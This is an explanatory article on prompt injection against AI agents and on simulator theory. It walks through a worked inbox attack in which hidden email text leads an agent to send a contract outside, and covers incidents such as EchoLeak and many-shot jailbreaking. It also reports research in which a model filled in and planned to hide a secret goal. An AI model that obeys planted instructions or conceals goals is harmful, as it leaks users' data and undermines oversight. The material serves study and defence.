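# Prompt injection of AI agents and what simulator theory says about it

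## How an agent reads text, and how a stranger's text can direct it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting it. The attacker writes text that the software will later pass to the model, such as an email or a web page, and words it so that the model follows it as if it came from the software's developer or user. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a mail client or a browser, to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Developers have known about the problem since 2022 but have not eliminated it. One proposed explanation comes from simulator theory, which holds that a language model infers from its input what kind of text it is continuing and who is speaking, and then continues accordingly.

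### One string of text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one; the software appends that token and runs the model again. The sequence the model receives at each step is its context, and its prediction depends only on that context and the parameters set in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that if someone deletes a turn of the conversation from the context, the model predicts as if the exchange never happened.

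A base model, trained only to predict text, does not answer questions reliably. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. People got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue, with a user label before the question and an assistant label after it. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI built this format into ChatGPT in 2022. The software inserted the labels as role tags, which users could not change, and post-training on tagged conversations taught the model to reply as the assistant. Developers later added a tag for tool results and another for the model's private reasoning, each to meet an immediate engineering need.

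A user cannot forge a tag by typing it. Yeung (2026) explains in *Inside the Prompt* that the software first converts the words of the conversation into tokens, then adds the tags as special tokens with numbers outside the ordinary range. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the genuine opening of a system segment is three tokens, while the same characters typed by hand are thirteen. The two are therefore distinguishable in principle, but Yeung reports that many models follow the typed imitation anyway.

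### An inbox with one hostile email

An agent is a model run in a loop. When the model's output has the form of a tool call, a surrounding program runs the tool, wraps the result in tool tags, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer string. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to summarize the morning's unread mail. There are three messages, and an attacker wrote the second. After the agent fetches them, the model's next input is as follows, from top to bottom.

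| Role tag | What the segment contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Instructions for an email assistant, with descriptions of tools that read mail, search files and send messages | Developer |
| User | A request to summarize the unread mail | User |
| Reasoning | A note that the mail has to come first | Model |
| Assistant | A call to the mail-reading tool | Model |
| Tool | First email: a meeting has moved to Thursday | Colleague |
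| Tool, same segment | Second email: a question about a late delivery, then a paragraph in white type on a white background, asking whoever handles this mailbox to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address | **Attacker** |
| Tool, same segment | Third email: a newsletter | Publisher |
| (next output) | Empty; the model's prediction starts here | Model |

The attacker controls the sender's name, the subject line and the body of one email, but can't change the developer's instructions or the tool tag. The white type hides the paragraph from the user, but not from a model that receives only the extracted text.

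The table also makes the model's task look easier than it is. The real input has no rows and lacks the right-hand column, which records where each piece of text came from. The tool tag separates the mail from the user's request, but it encloses both the colleague's text and the attacker's. Ye and colleagues show the same layout for an agent that has just fetched an Amazon page, where the injection is a few tokens inside an enormous block of tool output.

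The model now predicts what comes next. It may write a summary of the three emails, perhaps with a remark that the second contains an odd request. It may also write a call to the file-search tool. The surrounding program then runs the search with the user's permissions, because a call that serves the attacker has the same form as one that serves the user. The contract comes back in tool tags, and the context now includes a step that the model itself took toward the attacker's goal. One more call sends the contract out, and the user may still get a good summary.

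### Who outranks whom

Developers intend the tags to prevent this by showing how much authority each piece of text has. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that sorts injections into six classes by how attackers construct them, summarizes the ranking in a table based on several vendors' documents. Hard rules from the company that trained the model rank highest, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's instructions, and the user's message. Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents and uploaded files have no authority. The vendors disagree on some points, such as where to rank the model's own earlier turns, and Damianakis and Psounis warn against reading their table as a standard.

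OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one in a conflict. The model should generally write a mocking "roast" if a user asks for one, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse, but it should refuse to help a user with a bomb, because a hard rule outranks the user. The treatment of tool text has changed between versions. The first version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked platform over developer over user over tool, and required the model to treat instructions inside tool outputs and attachments as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data outside the ranking and ignored by default.

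Under either version, the agent in the inbox case should give the user the summary they asked for and at most mention the email's request, because the email has no authority over the agent. But the order of authority describes how a model ought to behave, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it. An operating system protects a file by checking permissions in code on every access, whereas a language model has to learn the ranking from training examples and apply it anew in each prediction, which is why Yeung describes such safeguards as probabilistic.

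### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages). In a prompt injection, the attacker places text x in u or d so that the model treats x as a high-authority instruction and violates s or the intent of u. If x is in the user's message, the injection is direct, and the user is attacking the developer's instructions. If x is in the data, as in the inbox attack, the injection is indirect, and the attacker is a third party who may never touch the software.

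The attacker's problem is then a search. Let V be the vocabulary, k the length of the attack in tokens, R the model's response and O the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for the text that brings the probability of success as close as possible to

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[R achieves O],

where the probability reflects the randomness in how the model generates its response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an attack of 50, there are 10²⁵⁰ candidates, far too many for either side to try. The supremum is the awkward part for defenders. A defense that stops nearly every known attack has lowered the average success of attacks, and may have left the success of the best one where it was.

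A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse, while an injection overrides a developer's or user's instructions, whatever the content. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker who makes a customer-support bot recommend a competitor, which breaks only the application's rules. If someone instead disguises a forbidden request as a grandmother's bedtime story and gives it to a model with no developer instructions, that is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. An attack can also be both, since injected text can ask for forbidden content.

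Forwarding a contract is an ordinary task for an email assistant, and the user might ask for it another day. Safety training that teaches a model to recognize harmful requests helps little when the request comes from a stranger's email, because the only thing wrong with the request is who made it.

### From a translation trick to planted web pages

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text into French, instead followed an instruction inside the text. When Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks, the model still followed the instruction. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection.

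In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and a visitor who types a fragment of a command gets the database to execute it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never parses the input as a command. Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one parameter for instructions and another for data, but a reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he wrote that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on current architectures.

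In those first examples the attacker wrote straight into the application's input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead plants instructions in text the application will read. Microsoft's Bing Chat had a sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page worked even when the user couldn't see them. They named email as another route, and predicted that a message could make one mail assistant pass the attack on to the next. They also observed that an attacker might only need to give the model a goal, because it could work out the conversation and the persuasion itself. In one of their demonstrations, which Willison (2023) linked in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, the planted text changed both the model's task and the character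 it was playing, turning the chatbot into a "Social Engineer" that drew personal information out of the user.

### Incidents, and how common injections are

The best-documented case in a commercial product closely resembles the inbox example. It involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which the company Aim Security developed in January 2025. The attacker sent an employee one email, phrased as normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it pulled that email into its context alongside internal documents. Copilot then wrote confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send them to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and the public learned of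 it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming mail, and reportedly lets customers keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. Both fixes limit what reaches the model, but they don't change what it does with an instruction that gets through.

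In 2025, researchers showed that an email could direct ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. The agent sent the data from the service's own machines, so the victim's company might see no trace of it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same flaw.

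Criminals have started to try prompt injection as well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covered websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once. The same month, the security firm Sublime Security saw fake invoices of around $88,000 go to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the invoices as carrying an instruction that was invisible to people but readable by an email agent. These reports document attempts and give little evidence of how many succeeded.

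In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 archive of the open web for almost 4,000 phrases that suggest an injection, then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed four fifths of them, often to detect or repel AI crawlers. Additional sources brought the total to about 15,400, and 95% of those came from 54 templates. When the researchers had 13 models summarize pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. That peak occurred with smaller models given plain text, and the rate fell to around 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

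That finding offers limited reassurance because the method finds crude injections best. A search for stock phrases would probably miss an email like EchoLeak's, which looked like business correspondence and evaded Microsoft's own injection detector. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) has the same limitation. Its scan found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and experiments, with little sophistication, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

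### A bug, or a consequence?

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in any practical sense, solve it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says much the same for Google. This agreement doesn't settle whether the difficulty is a bug or follows from how language models work. Models may simply not have learned yet to give a role tag more weight than the wording inside it, in which case the difficulty is a stubborn bug that better training or a different input format could fix. But it may instead arise because any text in the context can influence what a model does next. That influence also makes the model useful, since an agent that ignored its mail could not summarize it. If simulator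 theory is right, the model has only its context to infer what is going on and who is speaking, so a stranger who writes part of the context supplies some of the evidence.

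## The claim that context determines behavior, and what it predicts

Simulator theory started as a description of base models. A writer using the name janus set it out in "Simulators", an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 September 2022, ten days before Willison named prompt injection. The forum's wiki entry, *Simulator Theory*, calls it an "ontology or frame", which is fair, since the essay mostly supplies a vocabulary. Turning that vocabulary into testable claims about hostile emails takes some work.

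### One simulator, many characters

During pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability p to each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, −log p, for the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and if it gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, whether or not the continuation is true or kind, so the best prediction after the opening of a conspiracy theorist's post is more conspiracy theory.

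In the essay, janus called this the simulation objective and compared the trained model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, whether the student passes or fails, so the result reflects the student's knowledge and not a flaw in the laws. In this comparison, the model corresponds to the laws, and the text changes according to them. A character in the text may have beliefs and goals, and may disappear when the scene changes. The model continues the character without sharing its goals, and would continue the character's enemy in the same way.

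The same parameters can produce opposed characters because the training text contains both sides. A thriller has a thief and a detective, and the web has both phishing emails and security teams' warnings about them. A model that could continue only one side would predict the other badly, and training would correct it. "Simulators" claims that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit, and that the context determines which one it simulates. For example, janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program than when it was a plain request for a sorted list.

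*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made the part about characters precise enough to test. It argued that a language model, while predicting the next word, can infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the context's likely author, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes. Andreas used a toy encyclopedia to show why prediction would lead to this. A third of its authors believed the propositions in set A, a third believed those in set B, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 generated articles. Each contained ten propositions by a single author, with no label for the author's type.

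The network's articles contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent. 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the author from the article's text alone because the author is the best predictor of the rest of the article.

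Andreas's evidence from a large model came from a test of questions that people on the internet usually answer incorrectly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%, although neither prompt contained information about the test questions. Andreas described the inferences as partial and the experiments as covering narrow aspects of belief and intention.

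In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to conversation. A chatbot built on a base model begins with a hidden prompt that briefly describes the character it should play. As the conversation goes on, new text extends or overwrites that description, and the role changes with it. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one, but gives answers that fit its previous answers. If the player asks it to redo the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Likewise, the model never commits to one character, and each new line narrows or shifts the range of characters that fit the text so far. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", and that a base model has no authentic voice of its own.

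### Three things the claim can mean

"Context determines behavior" can be a truism, an empirical claim or a very bold one, and arguments about simulator theory often slide between them.

On the trivial reading, the claim means only that a model's predictions depend on its parameters and its context. This is true by construction and implies nothing about prompt injection. It would be true even of a model that ignored every instruction in every email, because a function of the whole context can give the same output whatever one part contains.

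The substantive reading is that the model infers from its context what situation the text comes from and who is speaking, then continues the text to fit both. This could be false, since a model might instead learn many rules linking phrases to responses, or take the speaker's identity from the role tag and ignore other clues. The encyclopedia and Professor Smith prompts support the substantive reading, at least for models without much post-training. This reading is still compatible with a safe agent. If training made the tool tag overwhelming evidence that the text inside came from a stranger with no authority, the model could infer the situation correctly every time.

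The strong reading holds that no character produced by training is stable against a contrary context, so for any Assistant, however well trained, some text will make the model continue as someone else. To matter for security, that text must also be short enough to fit in an email and easy enough to find. It must also work as only part of the context, because the attacker in the inbox example writes one message while the developer and user write the rest. Andreas's prompts set the scene for the whole exchange, which makes it much easier to change a character. Shanahan and colleagues come close to the strong reading when they remark that it is role play all the way down, but they restrict the remark to base models and call the effect of later training unclear.

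### What post-training does to the picture

People use post-trained models, so the theory needs an account of the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the fullest one and credits the basic idea to janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If training rewards a particular reply to a request, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would give that reply.

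This explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had revealed the Assistant to be malicious. The broader malice did not appear when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code, since writing bad code on request is only obedience. Marks and colleagues also cite work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is. The base model has the same axis, which seems to represent helpful, professional people there. In post-trained models, the context of some conversations, such as emotional ones, was enough to push the model away from the Assistant end and make its behavior less Assistant-like.

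Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on the open question of how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. At one end, the model is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine, and every goal it seems to have belongs to a character running on it. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training may build a simple router that picks which character to run, perhaps to serve a goal that none of the characters has. They add that the model may be continuing a whole story, in which a helpful Assistant could turn out to be corrupt because the plot calls for it.

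Marks and colleagues don't discuss prompt injection, but how it would work depends on which view of the model is right. If the model is like an operating system, an attacker has to change the character or what the character believes about its situation. If a router chooses the character, the attacker could target that choice, and even a perfectly loyal Assistant would be no protection once the router had picked another character. The shoggoth view fits simulator theory worst, because a model with its own goals might disregard a stranger's text for reasons unrelated to the character the text implies.

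Some of the evidence for the operating-system view comes from removing the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request, without any role tags, for a poem about cats. The model treated the request as a string inside a programmer's notebook file and produced the rest of the file's formatting instead of a poem. In their experience, post-trained models outside the chat format generally write much like base models.

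A model can also stop writing as the Assistant even when the role tags are all in place. When a user's message consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly braces, a common placeholder in code, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with a long stretch of Python code. This was not an injection, since the code was harmless and the message came from the user's own turn, but it shows a post-trained model treating the content of a turn as evidence about what kind of text it is in.

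Other observations are evidence against the idea that post-training leaves a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful task it dislikes. In one version, it gave the outcome that led to the preferred task a probability of 88%, and the other outcome 1%. The base model gave each about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even without a chat format. These results can be reconciled with the operating-system view by supposing that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. If so, training can make some traits hold in contexts far from the ones it used, which weakens the strong reading but helps people defend agents.

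### Objections to the theory

Critics on LessWrong objected that predicting text is different from imitating the person who wrote it, and often harder. For example, a web page may list a hash followed by the password it was computed from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the page started with the password, but a model reading from left to right would have to reverse the hash to predict the password, so simulating that person would not help. Models also know more than any single person, so they write some things that no human author could have written. Some readers of "Simulators" had inferred that models could never exceed human ability, and that inference has proved wrong.

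Defenders reply that the theory describes how text develops when a model extends it token by token, and makes almost no claim about the computation inside. This answers the point about hashes, but it invites the complaint that the theory is now empty, since almost any program that works in steps could count as a simulator. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, also steps through positions. Defenders answer that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, would not go on playing like Carlsen, because it plays to win whatever came before. A language model's style, skill and apparent aims all change with the preceding text, and an attacker who plants text in an agent's context relies on this.

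A more serious worry is that the theory can explain any result after the fact. One critic of the persona account argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model in the insecure-code experiment had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that it had become a careless programmer. Supporters replied that the flaws in the training examples were too blatant for mere carelessness. They also pointed to a cleaner case, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The critic granted that this case was harder to dismiss, but still asked for surprising predictions made in advance. That seems to me the right standard for using the theory in security, where many of the relevant experiments already exist.

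Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may also make the theory less reliable. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of it will allow more behavior that no character explains. They had not found their account becoming less reliable during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training, but they present this only as an impression.

Some claims made in the name of simulator theory fail even if the theory's assumptions are granted. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that a prompt for a well-behaved character also makes its villainous opposite easier to bring out, and that conversations tend to drift toward the villain and stay there. This supposedly happens because a villain can pretend to be good for a while but a good character never acts like a villain, so a single bad act shows that the character is the villain.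 The forum's entry on the *Waluigi Effect* treats most chatbot jailbreaks as examples.

A comment under Nardo's post tests this logic with two programs, one printing random bits and the other printing only zeros. A single 1 permanently rules out the all-zeros program, but no run of zeros completely rules out the random one, so by Nardo's reasoning the output should drift toward randomness. But an ideal reasoner that starts with even odds on the two programs and generates each bit from its current beliefs will print zeros forever half the time, exactly as the starting odds imply. A model's own output therefore gives it no reason, on average, to drift toward the villain. This holds only for text that the model generated from its own predictions, and an attacker can choose the text that favors the villain most.

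### Five predictions about untrusted text

The theory has consequences for agents that read strangers' text. Each one needs a particular reading of the theory, and each could fail.

| | Prediction | Reading it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models judge who is speaking from how text reads | Substantive | The role tag settles the speaker, whatever the style |
| 2 | Text that changes the apparent situation or character can redirect an agent without giving an order | Substantive | Only text containing an order redirects agents |
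| 3 | More evidence for a rival character shifts behavior further | Substantive, if evidence adds up | Behavior stays the same as the evidence grows |
| 4 | Training makes bad continuations rarer, not impossible | Strong | Training stops a type of attack, and persistent attackers cannot revive it |
| 5 | Susceptibility comes from pretraining, so it appears without instruction training | Substantive | Base models ignore injections that post-trained models follow |

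None of the theorists discussed here published these predictions as forecasts about untrusted text. In "Simulators", the person running the model chooses the prompt, and janus thought it was good for safety that training gives the model no incentive to control its prompt. For an agent that reads email, the same indifference is a weakness. Andreas warned briefly that people could prompt models to simulate malign users. Shanahan and colleagues came closest, writing that a conversation can overwrite the character the designers intended and that role-played actions have real consequences once the model can send email or access a bank account. But they described users overwriting the character and never considered a third party whose text arrives through a tool. Other writers on LessWrong mentioned prompt injection when discussing the theory, but they meant users getting around a chatbot's filters.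 The theory therefore deserves less credit for matching existing experiments than it would for having forecast their results.

Most pretraining documents don't reliably label who wrote each sentence, so a model has to infer it from vocabulary, tone, layout and subject, as Andreas's network did. Post-training adds role tags as one more clue. Simulator theory therefore predicts that if a paragraph inside a tool result is worded like a user's request, the wording will have some influence on who the model treats as the speaker, despite the tag. The theory doesn't predict how much. Ye and colleagues tested this in 2026, and Willison (2026) summarized their finding as models apparently taking the style of a text more seriously than the text itself.

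Many defenses look for instructions, so an attack that contains none may get past them. Suppose the hostile email in the inbox example asks for nothing, but makes the context resemble the record of an office where the assistant routinely sends new contracts to an outside reviewer and has not yet sent today's. A model that continues the situation it infers could send the contract because that is what happens next in such a record. Simulator theory predicts that this will sometimes work, but so does any account on which agents act on false information, since a loyal human assistant might fall for the same email. A change in the assistant's character would be more distinctive evidence for the theory, because a deceived assistant is still trying to serve the user.

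Marks and colleagues produced such a change by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with part of a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the usual goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover, and then planned how to hide it, though no one had told it to adopt a goal. An email's sender can't normally write in the model's reasoning segment. But if models judge who is speaking by how text reads, text elsewhere that resembles the model's reasoning could have some of the same effect.

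If a model weighs evidence about who is speaking, ten consistent signs of a rival character should move it further toward that character than one sign would. The effect should also grow gradually, unlike a password, which either works or doesn't. Both predictions assume that the model keeps updating even when role tags identify the speaker. A model could instead infer characters but stop updating once the tags had settled the question, and an attacker would then gain nothing from a longer document.

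The weak form of the prediction about training is that no amount of training makes any continuation strictly impossible. This needs no theory, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. But a probability of one in a trillion would satisfy any defender. The strong form is more useful. It holds that an attacker who can choose the text will find a context in which the bad continuation is likely, even after training has made it rare elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently refused to continue the anthrax list, which shows that a trained trait can hold in an unfamiliar setting, but that was a fixed test, and nobody was adjusting the text to defeat the refusal. Meaningless strings that break safety training give the strong form little support, since Marks and colleagues regard them as exploiting bugs in the model and not as evidence for another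 character.

Base models offer the clearest way to test simulator theory against the idea that agents follow injections because developers trained them to obey. Ordinary documents often contain passages that change what comes next, such as a forwarded message or a new speaker, and a base model has to follow these changes to predict well. Given the transcript of an email assistant that has just opened a hostile message, it should sometimes continue with the assistant following the message's instructions, even though no one has trained the model to follow instructions. If obedience training is the cause, a base model should be much less susceptible. Recent base models make this comparison harder to interpret because their pretraining data includes text about earlier chatbots, from which they may have learned how an obedient Assistant behaves. A base model trained before chatbots became common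 would give a cleaner test.

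## How evidence in the context shifts behavior, in probabilities

If a language model infers its situation from its context, each sentence of a hostile email is evidence, and probability theory determines how much that evidence should change the model's output. This rule can be used to calculate how long an email would have to be to redirect an agent. The required length depends heavily on who the model infers wrote the email.

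### The mixture formula

Let c be the context, y a possible continuation, and h a hypothesis about the situation, such as "a careful assistant is summarizing mail" or "the assistant is following the stranger's plan". Then

P(y|c) = Σₕ P(h|c) · P(y|h,c).

The probability of y is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is given the context. In the inbox example, y is the tool call that sends the contract out. That call is almost certain if the assistant is following the stranger's plan and almost impossible if a careful assistant is summarizing mail, so its probability is roughly the weight on the first hypothesis.

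The formula is an identity, so it holds even on the trivial reading of simulator theory. The substantive reading adds that the hypotheses concern situations and speakers, and that their weights change roughly as Bayes' rule requires. That rule is P(h|c) = P(h) · P(c|h) / P(c), where P(h) is the weight on h before the model reads the context. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another cancels P(c) and leaves the odds form:

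P(h₁|c) / P(h₂|c) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(c|h₁) / P(c|h₂)].

The first bracket is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the context is under h₁ than under h₂. When the context arrives sentence by sentence, the overall likelihood ratio is the product of one ratio per sentence, each calculated given the sentences before it. The logarithm of the overall ratio is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the sentence ratios.

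Suppose the prior odds for "following the stranger's plan" are 1 to 999, and the email contains five sentences that are each four times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. Together they multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes them 1,024 to 999, or a probability of about 51%. The probability would be about 20% after four such sentences and 80% after six. Each sentence multiplies the odds by the same amount, but nearly all of the change in behavior happens within a few sentences.

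### In-context learning as inference

Researchers in this field first used the formula to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, when a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German on one line and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian on another, GPT-3 completes a line about Marie Curie with "Polish". The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) with first explaining this ability as Bayesian inference.

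In Xie and colleagues' account, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that makes it coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening sentences. A prompt made of examples reads unnaturally, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but every example is still evidence for the same concept. They proved that with enough examples the predictions become as accurate as possible, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. Small networks trained on synthetic documents behaved as the proof suggested, and the effect depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

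The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the separators between examples are about equally likely under every concept. Xie and colleagues mention that an adversarial separator could look like part of an example, but they assume this doesn't happen. This is the case that matters for an agent reading a stranger's email, because the attacker can write text that looks like a boundary between speakers.

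### What hundreds of examples do

The best-known test on commercial models is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote a fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then added a new harmful question at the end. The attack on Claude 2.0 failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. In a separate test using yes-or-no personality questions, around 128 examples were enough to make five models from four developers answer as a malevolent character would. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses language close to simulator theory's, describing the examples as showing the "assistant" persona misbehaving until the model continues the pattern.

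Success followed a power law. If n is the number of examples, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply was

C · n^(−α) + K,

where C, α and K are constants fitted to the data. The same form described learning on harmless tasks. Ordinary safety training made the harmful reply less likely when there were no examples, but it did not reduce α, the rate at which additional examples helped the attacker. Training on instances of the attack itself had the same limited effect. In the language of odds, training had lowered the prior and left the evidence as strong as before.

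Some details fit an inference about character better than simple copying. Examples drawn only from discriminatory requests did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests about deception, whereas examples from many other categories did. Examples of a single kind are good evidence of an assistant with one particular vice, but it takes varied examples to suggest one that will answer anything. Swapping the user and assistant labels in the dialogue did not slow the effect. But Anil and colleagues showed that two simple pattern-copying mechanisms in a stripped-down network would also produce power laws, so the shape of the curve alone can't establish that a model is inferring characters.

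Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve from Bayes' rule. Let ρₘ be the prior weight of task m, and Pₘ the probability that task m gives to an example of the kind shown. After n such examples the weight of task m is proportional to ρₘ · Pₘⁿ, so the mixture formula gives the next example a probability of

Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ · Pₘⁿ.

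The researchers fitted this law to the first 5% of each curve from small networks trained on synthetic data. It predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a plain power law. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the competing formulas fitted about equally well. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior on unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the weight on that behavior still rose to its ceiling. They suggest that developers may spend too little computation on instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, to change what a model knows about each task. In their synthetic experiments, one method of training on preferences did change more than the prior, so the kind of training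 may also matter.

### How fast the evidence adds up

Five sentences with a ratio of 4 reach even odds in the worked example only if each one counts in full. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that later examples count for less. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered questions as, say, a psychopath would, and measured how likely it was to answer the next one in character. The log odds closely followed

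b + γ · N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b represents the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is now the rate at which additional evidence loses force. They could also shift the curve by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which acted like a change in the prior. Across five personality datasets, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. It also predicted well how many examples would tip the model into the new character.

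Even a moderate discount makes a large difference. If α were 0.5, an illustrative value, the five sentences in the hostile email would raise the probability of following the stranger's plan to about 2%, and the attacker would need 25 such sentences to raise it to 50%. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, and it allows for only two hypotheses at a time. It is a much better guide to the general shape of the response than to the effect of one email.

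*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against taking Bayes' rule literally. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect to learn from data it makes up. If it has seen the results for 50 patients in a drug trial and invents results for more, its prediction for the next real patient should stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues tested this condition, called the martingale property, on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple synthetic data. The property held over short invented sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not fall with more data in the way a Bayesian learner's would.

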